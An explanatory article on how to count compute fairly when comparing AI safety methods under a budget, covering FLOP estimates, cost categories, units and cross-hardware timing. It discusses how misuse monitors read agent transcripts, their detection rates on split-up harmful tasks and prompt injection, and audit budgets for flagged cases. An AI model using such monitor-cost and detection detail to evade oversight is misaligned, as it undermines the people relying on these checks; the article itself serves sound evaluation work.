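# How to charge compute fairly when evaluating safety methods under a cost budget

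## What is charged when a safety method is tested under a budget?

A safety method is any technique meant to prevent, detect or measure harmful behaviour by an AI model. Researchers increasingly compare these methods under a cost budget, which limits the resources a method may use and defines what counts towards that limit. The rule for what counts can matter more than the limit itself. If one test counts all the compute used to build a method and another counts only the compute used to run it, the two tests can rank the same methods in opposite orders even when every measurement is correct.

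One common safety method is a monitor, a system that reads a model's inputs, outputs or internal states and flags harmful ones. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, ran 17 monitor configurations over about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents. They treat the monitor as a second layer of defence on top of safety training, which changes the model itself so that it handles harmful requests better. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, gave small reasoning models 300 iterations of such training, with a reward for safe answers and a penalty for missing a target length. They then ran a red-team test, which attacks a model on purpose and records how it holds up, using 60 jailbreak queries, requests that try to get a model to break its rules.

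### Why cost enters the comparison

A ranking by score alone favours whoever uses the most computing power (compute). Balaji and colleagues make this complaint about reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A leaderboard that ranks only by accuracy rewards very long reasoning, or a vote over many attempts, and evaluations rarely report the computing time per question. Rankings of safety methods can be distorted in the same way, and the people who develop these methods seem to have a small share of the compute at AI companies.

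It is hard to say how small safety research's share of compute is. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a company should divide its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. The measured figure Gan cites comes from one company, Anthropic, where about 6% of research compute went to safety in a single week of 2026. Anthropic published it in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), dates the week to 13 to 20 July and puts the share at about 12% if one counts only the AI research that AI itself carries out.

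According to IT之家, Anthropic excluded from both percentages work that improves safety and capability together, and also the compute that runs its safety classifiers, so the company calls the estimate conservative. It also points out that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, which makes the share a poor measure of effort. Gan notes that the labels were best-effort, and that Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". Gan assumes a starting point of 50% of all compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. Gan also recalls that OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023 to work on aligning superintelligence, and that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These are shares of different totals, so the gaps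 between them are only suggestive.

Better record-keeping would help somewhat. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every workload and classify chip-hours as capability work or other work, but they concede that capability work is hard to define precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary is too fuzzy for any classification to be perfect, and worry that companies might reframe their work to get a more convenient label. The 6% is best read as an order of magnitude. Even so, when safety research gets roughly 5–10% of research compute, a method that needs ten times as much compute as its rival for the same protection crowds out other safety work.

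Running a finished monitor may be charged to a different budget than developing it. Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure, which uses invented figures, lists safeguard classifiers separately from research and development. A comparison that looks at only one part of a company's accounts can therefore miss either the monitor's development or its daily operation.

### Counting the arithmetic

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes each token using its parameters, the numbers set during training. The usual unit for this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. It measures arithmetic and does not depend on the machine.

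One run of a model over its input is a forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open language model for code, gives the standard derivation: each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Hence

forward-pass FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

To read 1,000 tokens, roughly a page and a half of English, a monitor with 8 billion parameters uses 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 1,000 = 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs, or 16 trillion operations.

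Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of Earth data, breaks down the compute for a layer with n parameters. The forward pass takes 2n FLOPs per token. The backward pass takes 4n, half to carry the error signal back to the layer's inputs and half to find the correction for the layer's own parameters. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOPs, three times as many as the forward pass alone. Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that Balaji and colleagues used, takes more than this because the model must first generate the answers it learns from and something must then score them.

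The shortcut leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in its context. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) gives the missing forward-pass term as 2 × layers × context length × attention width, per token. For a model shaped like Meta's Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers and an attention width of 4,096, that adds just under 2% at a context of 1,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, a model of the same shape would use more compute for attention than for everything else, and the true total would be nearly three times the shortcut's estimate. Transcripts of AI agents can run long, so any comparison between a monitor that reads whole transcripts and one that reads single messages should include this correction. The error is tolerable at moderate lengths. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) made a fuller count for three Llama 2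 models at 4,096 tokens and came out 12% to 20% above the training shortcut. A difference of that size could change the result when two methods use similar amounts of compute, but not when the amounts differ tenfold.

### Four places where cost can fall

**Offline cost** is everything spent before the test begins, on training, data generation, tuning and building tables. For Balaji and colleagues, it includes the 300 training iterations and the use of Llama-Guard-3, an existing safety classifier that classified the model's answers during training to supply the reward. A monitor made of a general-purpose model and a written prompt has little visible offline cost, though someone had to train the model and someone had to find a prompt that works.

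**Marginal cost** is the extra compute needed to handle one more query once the offline work is done. Pramod and colleagues list how often each of their monitors runs. The simplest makes one call per message from the agent, with only that message as input. Another makes two calls, one to extract quotations from the conversation and one to score them. A third runs once per message from any participant, with the whole conversation so far as input.

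Counting calls hides much of the difference in compute between monitors. In a conversation of ten messages, each 100 tokens long, a monitor that reads each message once reads 1,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the conversation from the start at each message reads 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 tokens. Both make ten calls, but with 8 billion parameters the first uses 1.6 × 10^13 FLOPs and the second uses 8.8 × 10^13, unless it can reuse computation from earlier calls.

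Total monitoring compute also grows in proportion to traffic. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026 and found that its real-time monitoring had blocked about 0.002% of them. To illustrate the scale, if an 8-billion-parameter monitor read 1,000 tokens for each of a billion decisions, the month's monitoring would take 1.6 × 10^22 FLOPs, as much as training that same model on about 330 billion tokens.

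**The protected model's own compute** is easy to overlook, since no separate system runs. Balaji and colleagues found that their models gave safer answers when they reasoned for longer, so part of the protection came from the extra time the model spent reasoning. On an A100, a data-centre chip, their safety-trained model with 1.5 billion parameters took about 15 seconds to produce 1,024 tokens of reasoning on the jailbreak queries. The user has to wait for that reasoning, even on harmless requests if the longer setting applies to everyone. Attempts to reduce the compute can undo the protection. When the researchers stored each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, the share of safe answers at 512 tokens fell from 40% to 10%. With 8 bits, the loss was only 3% to 7%.

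**The evaluator's cost** is the cost of finding out whether the method worked. Balaji and colleagues scored the test answers with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-Guard-3, which has more than five times as many parameters as the smaller of the two models it judged, and so uses more than five times the FLOPs per token. The same classifier had also supplied the training reward, so its use falls under two kinds of cost. A rule that charges for "running the classifier" would be ambiguous unless it specified whether this meant during training or testing.

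Their own budget is narrower. It counts only the seconds the model spends reasoning and leaves out training and scoring. That suits a question about waiting time, but it shows little about whether the training was worth the compute. The limit was also loose. They describe 19.08 seconds for an 8-bit model and 14.91 seconds for a full-precision one as similar budgets, although the first is 28% longer. The two models' safety scores differed by 1.4%. A strict 15-second limit would have ruled out the 8-bit model at that setting.

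Monitoring research also uses "budget" for something other than compute. Pramod and colleagues hold each monitor to an audit budget, which limits false alarms to fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. The cap reflects the scarce time of the people who review flagged cases. IT之家 reports that after-the-fact monitoring at Anthropic marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so most urgent reach a human. But one monitor can use several times as much compute as another with the same rate of false alarms, so an audit budget doesn't limit compute.

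### What the budget is for

Which of these costs to charge depends on the purpose of the comparison. A researcher comparing ideas wants to know which one gives more protection for the same resources. That comparison should ignore differences in chip speed, but it has to count training and tuning, or at least hold them equal, because otherwise the better-funded team wins whether or not its idea is better.

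A company choosing what to deploy needs to know how much it will pay at its own volume of traffic. Offline cost may be almost nothing per query when spread over a billion queries, but it may be most of the total for a specialised model with a few thousand users. If another organisation has trained a monitor and given it away, the company pays nothing for the training, whereas a researcher might still want to charge the method for it. Delay to the protected model affects every customer, though a research comparison can reasonably leave it out.

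A budget can also limit an attacker's resources. The test should then measure the smallest budget that would let a capable attacker get past a defence. If part of the necessary work is already public, the attacker doesn't have to repeat it, so charging for it makes the defence look stronger than it is.

How research compute should be labelled also depends on the purpose. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that would let governments or companies slow AI progress, so they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. That is sensible for their purpose, but anyone who used the same labels to estimate how much companies spend on safety would get too low a figure.

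Even once the purpose is settled, four difficulties remain in charging compute fairly. First, a method may build on earlier work. Llama-Guard-3 existed before Balaji and colleagues began, and it is not obvious how much of its training compute, if any, should be charged to their method. Second, a method may reuse computation. A monitor that stores what it has read avoids processing most of the 5,500 tokens in the example above. A probe, a small classifier that reads internal states the protected model has already computed, avoids nearly all the reading, but producing those states still took compute. Third, the same FLOPs take different amounts of time and money on different machines, so a time measured on an A100 does not carry over to another chip. Fourth, papers may leave out the compute spent on search. A team that tries forty prompts for its monitor and publishes the best one can truthfully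 report the compute needed to run a single prompt, and readers can't tell that it tried thirty-nine others.

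## In what unit should compute be counted?

Evaluators must choose a unit before they can charge a method for earlier work, reuse or hidden search. The usual candidates are calls to a model, tokens, FLOPs, elapsed time, energy and dollars. These often rise and fall together, but not always, so the one that is easiest to obtain may be a poor substitute for the others.

In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared three versions of the transformer, the standard design for language models, and found that the ranking depended on whether they counted parameters, FLOPs or speed. The Universal Transformer reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it looks small by parameter count, although it does as much arithmetic as a model that doesn't share them. The Switch Transformer has very many parameters but uses only some of them for each token, so it looks inefficient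 by parameter count but efficient by FLOPs. A researcher who reports only the favourable number can mislead readers without stating anything false, perhaps without noticing.

### Two monitors compared

The same thing can happen with monitors. Suppose monitor X makes one call to a model with 70 billion parameters, which reads 1,000 tokens and writes a one-token verdict. Monitor Y makes five calls, one after another, to a model with 8 billion parameters. In each call the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 tokens of reasoning and verdict. By the forward-pass formula,

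X: 2 × (70 × 10^9) × 1,001 ≈ 1.4 × 10^14 FLOPs

Y: 5 × 2 × (8 × 10^9) × 1,500 = 1.2 × 10^14 FLOPs

| Unit | Monitor X | Monitor Y | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 5 | X |
| Tokens read and written | 1,001 | 7,500 | X |
| FLOPs | 1.4 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^14 | Y |
| Tokens written one after another | 1 | 2,500 | X |
| Dollars per million checks (assumed prices) | about $800 | $1,250 | X |

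Y uses about 14% fewer FLOPs than X, but over seven times the tokens and five times the calls. With a limit of 1.3 × 10^14 FLOPs per check, only Y would qualify, whereas only X would qualify with a limit of 2,000 tokens per check.

The prices in the table are assumptions, not quotes from any seller. Per million tokens, the larger model costs $0.80 for reading and $2.40 for writing, and the smaller one costs $0.10 and $0.30. If writing cost the same as reading, Y would cost $750 per million checks, slightly less than X. The dollar ranking therefore depends on how much more a seller charges for writing than for reading.

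### Calls and tokens

A call count measures how many times a method queries a model. It suits settings where the number of requests is limited, for instance by the provider. But it ignores the size of the model and the amount of text in each request, so a developer can make a method appear to use less compute by doing more work in each call.

The amount of work in a call can vary widely. Pramod and colleagues ran four families of monitor prompt with and without step-by-step reasoning before the score, keeping the number of calls the same. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, reasoning multiplied the output by 49 to 80; in one family it rose from 241 tokens per transcript to 16,727. With Qwen3.6, reasoning multiplied the output by 38 to 113.

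The extra output did little to improve detection. The researchers measured detection by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On attacks that split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, reasoning raised Gemma's AUC by 0.013 to 0.036 and lowered Qwen's by 0.004 to 0.024. If the budget had counted calls, Gemma's improvement would have seemed to require no extra compute. Answers can be long even when the prompt doesn't ask for reasoning. One such prompt, which has the model list its hypotheses in a set structure, produced about 52,600 tokens per transcript on Qwen3.6.

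A token count includes all of this, but it counts a token the same whether it passes through 70 billion parameters or 8 billion. A developer can lower the count by switching to a bigger model that writes less, as X does. Models also split text into tokens differently. Dehghani and colleagues discuss models that read single characters or bytes, which need many more tokens for the same sentence. And a single total doesn't separate tokens read from tokens written, a split that decided the dollar ranking above.

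### What a monitor reads, and how often

Pramod and colleagues keep reading and writing apart in their cost formula. For a monitor M and a transcript τ,

Cost(M, τ) = κ_in × Σ ℓ(V(τ_t)) + κ_out × N_s × Σ ℓ(o_t)

Both sums run over the points t at which the monitor gives a score. V(τ_t) is the part of the transcript so far that the monitor reads at that point, o_t is what it writes there, and ℓ counts tokens. N_s is the number of answers the monitor averages for each score. κ_in and κ_out are the prices per token read and written, and they vary roughly tenfold between cheap and expensive models.

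What a monitor reads at each point is its view, and the set of scoring points is its cadence. Together they decide how fast the cost grows. Take a transcript of N messages with m tokens each. A monitor that reads only the current message reads at most N × m tokens in total. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation at every message reads

m + 2m + … + Nm = m × N(N + 1)/2

tokens, which grows with the square of N. In the earlier example of ten 100-token messages, rereading multiplied the total by 5.5. With a hundred such messages, the second monitor reads 505,000 tokens against 10,000, or about 50 times as much. A cost measured on short transcripts can thus be far too low for long ones.

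Scoring only every second message cuts the amount the monitor reads by about half, but doubling the length of the conversation still roughly quadruples the total. Limiting the monitor's input to the last ten messages makes the growth linear, but leaves out the start of longer conversations. Pramod and colleagues add that the gap on real transcripts is smaller than the worst case, because many monitors skip some messages and messages vary in length.

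The extra reading improved detection. On the split-up tasks, a Gemma monitor had an AUC of 0.904 when it judged each of the agent's actions from the current message alone, and 0.952 when it read the whole conversation. On prompt injection, in which material that the agent reads contains a malicious instruction, the AUC rose from 0.921 to 0.985. Reading the whole conversation improved detection more for the compute it used than step-by-step reasoning did, though it takes more compute as conversations get longer.

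The formula multiplies only the writing by N_s, which fits a server that reads a text once and then writes several answers to it. Pramod and colleagues averaged five answers per score for the prompted monitors they ran on their own machines. If Y's five calls were five answers to the same prompt, the formula would count 1,000 tokens of reading instead of 5,000, and Y's arithmetic would fall to 5.6 × 10^13 FLOPs, 40% of X's. The section on cached work below covers whether an evaluator should allow that saving.

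### FLOPs

FLOPs account for model size and don't depend on the machine, so they suit a comparison of ideas. But an evaluator needs the parameter count to calculate them, and companies that sell access to their models rarely publish it. The monitors that Pramod and colleagues used include two models with unpublished parameter counts, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5. An outsider can count the tokens these models use and the dollars they cost, but can only guess at their FLOPs.

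The published parameter count can also be the wrong one to use. Gemma 4 26B-A4B has about 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token, as the "A4B" in its name indicates. Qwen3.6 27B uses all of its 27 billion, so it needs nearly seven times as much arithmetic per token even though the two models have similar parameter counts.

Even a correct FLOP count leaves out the time a chip spends fetching data from memory or waiting for one step to finish before it can start the next. It also leaves out work done outside the model, such as running a program to check whether it is safe. *The Framework Tax* (2023), a study of language models in research and deployment, argues that in general FLOPs often fail to predict real-world efficiency, partly because some operations run in parallel much more easily than others.

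Dehghani and colleagues describe a common technique that breaks a network's large multiplications into smaller ones. It can remove 75% of the network's FLOPs, but the result may run slower on graphics chips, which handle one large multiplication better than several small ones. Developers can also optimize for FLOPs directly, as in the automated search that produced the EfficientNets, a family of image models. The EfficientNets are among the best for accuracy per FLOP, but a rival family, the Swin Transformers, is more accurate at a given speed.

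### Time and energy

Elapsed time includes memory traffic and waiting, but it can refer to two easily confused measures: latency, which is how long one request takes, and throughput, which is how many requests a machine finishes in a given time. In an example from Dehghani and colleagues, a machine that processes a batch of 100 items in one second has a throughput of 100 items per second, but each item takes one second. A developer who quotes throughput from full batches can make a monitor look fast even if every user waits a long time for it.

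The time a model takes to generate text is only loosely related to the amount of arithmetic it does. Balaji and colleagues measured the speed of their safety-trained models on jailbreak queries, using a single A100 chip. The model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 72 tokens per second and the one with 8 billion wrote 31, so the larger model took only 2.3 times as long per token while doing more than five times the arithmetic. Storing the smaller model's parameters in 8 bits instead of 16 raised its speed to 107 tokens per second, although the number of operations stayed the same.

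The explanation is probably the time the chip spends reading memory. To write each token, it has to fetch the model's parameters, and it can't begin the next token until it has finished the current one. At 31 tokens per second, the 8-billion-parameter model performs about 500 billion operations per second, less than 0.2% of the chip's advertised peak of 312 trillion. Balaji and colleagues ran one query at a time. A chip that serves many users at once uses each fetch for all of them, so it wastes much less of its capacity. Speed also depended on the test, and the smaller model wrote only 42 tokens per second on competition mathematics.

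At 31 tokens per second, monitor Y takes about 80 seconds to write its 2,500 output tokens. If its calls don't depend on each other, five such chips could run them in parallel in about 16 seconds, without reducing the total work. Monitor X reads its 1,000 tokens in parallel and writes one, which would probably take about a second on suitable hardware. That difference is decisive for a monitor that must approve an action before the agent takes it, but almost irrelevant for one that reviews transcripts overnight. More or faster chips can shorten the time, so a limit in seconds means little unless the evaluator also specifies the hardware (see the next section).

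Energy is power multiplied by time. If the A100 drew 300 watts, an assumed figure, Y's 80 seconds would use 24,000 joules, or nearly 7 watt-hours. If the same chip served thirty requests at once without slowing down, each would account for a thirtieth of that. Energy is a sensible unit for an operator whose data centre is short of electricity, but it leaves out the price of the chips. It also depends on which equipment is measured, since a developer can report the chip alone and omit cooling, memory and the rest of the server. *Compute-Efficient Deep Learning* (2022), a survey of training methods, finds that every efficiency measure it covers either reflects the cost people care about only indirectly or depends on factors such as hardware, location and time.

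### Dollars need a date

Companies pay for compute in dollars, and only in dollars can the cost of running a model be added to the wages of the people who review its alarms. But a price also reflects the seller's margin and discounts. A method can look cheap because its developer used a promotional rate or cached-token prices, or because the developer owns the model and charged itself only for electricity.

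Prices also change quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold per year. The estimate is based on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a team that runs its evaluation six months after a rival could report a cost 3.6 times lower for the same performance, even if its method is no more efficient.

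Averages like this don't reliably correct old figures. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, fell from 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a drop of more than 700-fold, while the average rate would give less than 50-fold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that also differ by task, with prices falling 24.5-fold per year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another. All of these rates describe the cheapest model that reaches a given score at each date. The price of a particular model may hardly change, so an evaluator can't divide an old monitor's bill by 13 for every year that has passed.

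The price businesses pay per token is yet another measure. Fortune (2026), using data from the payments company Ramp, put the effective price for American businesses at $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by early September, a fall of 41%. Over the last weeks of that period, the share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from about 53% to 45%, so some of the price drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models. The safest course when comparing safety methods is to price them all from the same list on the same day and publish the token counts, so that others can recalculate the cost later.

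### When "matched compute" matches only one thing

Researchers often give every method the same compute, but they still have to choose which unit to hold equal. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model together. The solver writes a program or declines the task, and the auditor tries to write a test that exposes a bug. They compared this pair with a solver trained alone. Both setups had 150 optimizer steps (updates to a model's parameters) in each of 80 training rounds. The lone solver received all 150, while the paired solver and auditor received 75 each.

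They say openly that this is what "matched compute" means in their paper. They also say that the pair takes more time and inference because it needs extra text from the auditor and extra program runs. As a rough estimate, generating a token and then training on it takes about 2 + 6 = 8 FLOPs per parameter. If the other model also reads or writes about as many tokens at every step, that adds 2 more FLOPs per parameter, or 25%, before counting any program runs.

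An extra 25% probably doesn't explain their result. When the solver was trained with an auditor and rewards that changed during training, wrong attempts fell from 61.9% to 28.6% of all answers, partly because the solver learned to decline tasks it would have got wrong. The solver trained alone ended at 62.2%. Somewhat more training would hardly have helped it, because its success rate on the held-out tasks it attempted had peaked in the fourth round and then stayed roughly flat. The 52% reduction that the researchers highlight is also relative to another solver-auditor pair, trained with fixed rewards, which had about the same overhead. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and if the results had been closer, the uncounted work could have changed which method did better.

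A second experiment in the paper has a similar gap. Agarwal and colleagues split a nearly constant number of optimizer steps into 40, 80 or 160 rounds. Each round ended with an evaluation, so runs with "matched" compute differed up to fourfold in their number of evaluations. Here the 40-round version did best, and counting the evaluations would have strengthened its lead. In 2021, Dehghani and colleagues warned about using steps as a unit of compute, because a step has no fixed size and some optimizers do several steps' worth of lookahead within one counted step.

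Matching FLOPs can also make a comparison unfair. Dehghani and colleagues describe a case in which researchers cut BERT, a standard language model, down to 20 million parameters and 6 layers so that it would use no more FLOPs than a new design with 425 million parameters and 40 layers. This left BERT too small to be a strong baseline. An evaluator who shrinks an established monitor to fit a new monitor's compute budget could accidentally weaken it in the same way.

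### Keeping separate counts

*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing how well language models resist jailbreaks, takes the more cautious approach of recording three units for every attack: queries, elapsed time and FLOPs. It records all three because studies of attacks on text have limited queries, compute or time, each in its own way. Researchers can compare attacks on image classifiers fairly by limiting how far each may alter the image, but text has no natural equivalent, and a realistic attacker can write almost anything. Of the four other toolboxes the paper compares it with, three track no budget, and the fourth records only the total time of a run.

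The toolbox defines a "query" as one forward pass of the model, which, taken literally, is different from a call. A model makes a new forward pass for each token it generates, so monitor Y would make 5 calls but 2,500 forward passes.

The toolbox also separates the compute used to find an attack prompt from the compute used to sample answers to it. One of its attacks searches very little but samples a great many answers, while another searches heavily and needs few answers. A single total would not show which attack takes less compute for someone who already has the prompt. The same separation would be useful for monitors.

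Dehghani and colleagues found that most cost measures move together within a single family of models, so tokens alone can reasonably be used to compare two prompts for the same monitor model if the prompts have a similar ratio of tokens read to tokens written. For comparisons across families, they recommend plotting performance against every available measure and limiting any claim to the set-up tested. For safety methods, a practical minimum would be to record the number of calls, the tokens read and written by each model, the parameters each model uses per token, the seconds taken on a named machine, and the date of any prices. A reader can work out most other units from this record, but can't recover any of them from a single total in dollars.

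## How can costs from different hardware be compared?

Real machines differ in several ways at once, so the speed-up from one to another depends on the method as well as the machine. A team could double its times from machine B to compare them with times from machine A only if B ran every program exactly twice as fast.

### Why the same algorithm runs at different speeds

Memory is one reason. A model has to fit in the chip's memory, and the space left over limits the batch size, the number of items the chip processes together. Larger batches usually keep the chip busier. An algorithm that stores extra data for every parameter may run well on a chip with 40 gigabytes (GB) of memory, but on a 16 GB chip it may need small, inefficient batches or not run at all.

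Chips also differ in the number formats they handle quickly. Nvidia's A100 has circuits for multiplying numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI, but the older V100 doesn't. A method that switches from 32-bit numbers to bfloat16 may therefore run much faster on an A100 and gain little on a V100.

The total compute used by several chips depends on how the work is divided among them. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Muon, an algorithm that transforms each matrix of parameter updates before applying it. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, each pass of the transformation takes 2m²n + m³ FLOPs, or about 2.1 × 10^11 for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The standard version repeats the calculation on every graphics chip (GPU), so a machine with four GPUs does 8.2 × 10^11 FLOPs to get one result.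 A better version divides the matrices among the GPUs, which then exchange their results. It does a quarter of the arithmetic, but its speed depends partly on the connections between the chips.

Hand-tuned code can matter just as much. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) compared JAX and PyTorch, two software frameworks for neural networks, on DeepSpeech, a speech recognition model. PyTorch had a custom kernel (a small program written for the GPU) for one type of layer. With it, the model trained in half the time JAX needed for the same mathematics. JAX's developers later added a similar kernel.

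### Three remedies and a difficult case

An evaluator can run every method on one machine, convert times from different machines using a calibration program, or count operations instead of time. All three approaches are less reliable for a method that suits one chip unusually well.

Suppose monitors P and Q have the same number of parameters and read the same text. P uses 16-bit numbers and Q uses an 8-bit format. Chip B has circuits for Q's format, while chip A must first convert Q's numbers to 16 bits. A general calibration program runs twice as fast on B as on A. The times below are invented.

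| Seconds per 1,000 checks | Monitor P | Monitor Q | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both run on chip A | 10 | 12 | P |
| Both run on chip B | 5 | 2 | Q |
| P run on A; Q run on B and converted to A | 10 | 4 | Q |
| Operations counted instead of time | same | same | neither |

Running both on one machine gives a correct answer for that machine, but the answer reverses on the other chip. Counting operations gives a tie, which hides a difference that would matter to anyone who owns either chip. Conversion does worst here, because it estimates that Q takes 4 seconds on chip A when it takes 12.

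The error arises because a running time has three parts:

time = (work ÷ general speed of the machine) × fit between method and machine

A calibration program estimates only a chip's general speed. P's fit is 1 on both chips, so its times convert correctly. Q's fit is 1.2 on A and 0.4 on B, so its converted time is wrong by a factor of three. A team that may choose its own hardware has an incentive to pick the chip with the best fit.

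### AlgoPerf's fixed machine

AlgoPerf, a benchmark for algorithms that train neural networks, is a well-documented example of the first remedy. Like a fair comparison of safety methods, it has to separate the effect of a better method from the effect of a faster computer. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) sets out its original rules, which required all official timing to take place on a machine with eight 16 GB V100 GPUs. The designers chose this machine because the main cloud companies rented it out at a moderate price. Entrants could prepare on any hardware.

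The benchmark measures how long a method takes to train a model to a target accuracy. Each task, or workload, fixes a dataset, a model, a target and a time limit, and timing stops when the model reaches the target on data kept out of training. For one image classifier in the 2025 competition, the target was an error rate of about 22.7% and the limit was 77,520 seconds, or about 21.5 hours. A method that missed the target got an infinite time.

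To combine results across workloads, AlgoPerf divides each method's time on a workload by the fastest method's time. A method that takes 12 hours where the fastest takes 10 has a ratio of 1.2. AlgoPerf then calculates the share of workloads on which the method's ratio is at or below each threshold from 1 to 4. The score is the average of these shares, so a method that is fastest on every workload scores 1.

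Ratios don't depend on the machine's general speed, since a machine that ran everything twice as fast would leave them unchanged. But they make a method's score depend on the other entrants. In the 2025 results, one method trained a model of molecules so quickly that several rivals took more than four times as long and got no credit for that workload. Without it, the top two methods would have swapped places.

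The rules also limit what entrants may change. In the original version, an entrant supplied four functions to update the model's parameters, set up the algorithm's internal state, select the training data and choose the batch size for each workload. The benchmark supplied everything else, including the model and the timing code. Dahl and colleagues banned faster GPU kernels and new compiler features, which could have sped up any entry. They also banned entrants from scheduling computation while the clock is stopped for accuracy checks.

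This limits the influence of engineering but doesn't eliminate it, so the same method can still score lower because of how it was programmed. The better version of Muon splits its calculation across GPUs, which the rules allowed because the split happens inside the function that updates parameters. In the 2026 results it scored 0.423 and came sixth of 13. With the same settings but the calculation repeated on every GPU, it would have scored 0.383 and come roughly eighth.

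Using a fixed machine also requires the evaluator to run every entry, which takes a lot of machine time. Scoring the 2025 competition's 17 entries, including baselines, took about 49,240 hours on the eight-GPU machine.

### One machine, two frameworks

AlgoPerf accepts entries in both JAX and PyTorch, so its organisers had to build every workload twice. Making the two versions mathematically equivalent was difficult. For instance, the frameworks start a layer's parameters from different random distributions by default, and JAX approximates a common function that PyTorch computes exactly.

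Speed was harder to match between JAX and PyTorch. Kasimbeg and colleagues found in 2025 that the gap could be as large as 60% without newer PyTorch features. They estimated full training times from the first 20% of a run with a standard algorithm. On a workload that predicts clicks on advertisements, JAX needed 127 minutes and PyTorch 213, a gap of 68%. After fixes and software upgrades, JAX needed 136 minutes and PyTorch 122. Across the eight workloads, the remaining differences were mostly within 12%, and neither framework was always faster.

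A smaller gap didn't always mean faster code. On the molecule workload, the gap fell from 30% to 12% even though both versions had become slower, with JAX's time rising from 306 to 399 minutes. Comparing costs on a fixed machine therefore requires keeping the software versions fixed too.

A 12% difference is large enough to affect close results. The winning self-tuning method was only about 8% faster than its baseline, and it ran in PyTorch while the baseline ran in JAX. The framework probably didn't cause that lead, because the repaired JAX workloads were about 2% faster on average. But on any single workload, a lead of that size could come from the software.

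For the 2026 results, Kasimbeg and colleagues replaced the eight V100s with four A100s, each with 40 GB of memory, and recalibrated the time limits. No single conversion factor would have turned the old limits into the new ones, because the limit for reconstructing medical scans fell from 8,859 to 2,745 seconds, while the limit for predicting clicks rose from 7,703 to 8,915. These changes also reflect what the organisers had learned from the first competition, so they don't show the effect of the hardware alone.

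The Schedule-Free AdamW algorithm came first in its PyTorch version, with a score of 0.568, and fifth in its JAX version, with 0.441. Both versions ran on the same chips with the same main settings. On DeepSpeech, each training step was over five times faster in PyTorch, partly because the organisers had switched off JAX's fast kernel after finding a bug in it. On ResNet, an image classifier, each step was 2.4 times slower in PyTorch, and the organisers don't yet know why.

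They attribute the different results to these differences in speed, but speed can't be the whole explanation. On translation, the two versions took about the same time per step, yet the PyTorch version reached the target in 43% of the time allowed and the JAX version never reached it. Something else in the software or the training must have differed. A safety researcher who rewrites a rival's monitor in another framework could introduce a similar difference without noticing.

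### Counting steps instead of seconds

Counting steps would remove most of these engineering problems. Dahl and colleagues rejected it because entrants can decide what happens in a step. They also rejected counting gradients, the calculations of how to change each parameter, because algorithms differ in which ones they compute and on how much data. Under either count, an algorithm gets no credit for needing less memory or for using time when the chip would otherwise be idle.

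Their own tests show how much the choice between counting steps and measuring time can matter. SAM, an algorithm that computes an extra gradient in each step, scored 0.73 when they counted steps and 0.12 when they measured time. NadamW, a more conventional algorithm, scored 0.83 by steps and 0.85 by time.

When Kasimbeg and colleagues measured cost in steps instead of seconds, the 2026 rankings hardly changed. No entry moved by more than one place, and the top four stayed the same. The JAX version of Muon, which has slow but effective steps, rose from tenth to ninth. However, this comparison understates the effect because the organisers stopped every run at the time limit. An algorithm that would have reached the target in few but very slow steps therefore failed on both measures. To compare steps fairly, the organisers would have needed to let each run continue to a step limit.

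For monitors, FLOPs are a better count than steps because they have a fixed meaning. But P and Q still have equal FLOP counts, and FLOPs don't include the memory traffic and waiting described in the previous section. An evaluator can use them to check a surprising time. If one monitor does half the arithmetic of another but takes twice as long, the cause may be poor code, a poor fit with the chip or a step that can't run in parallel. The cause is worth identifying before concluding that the method itself is slow.

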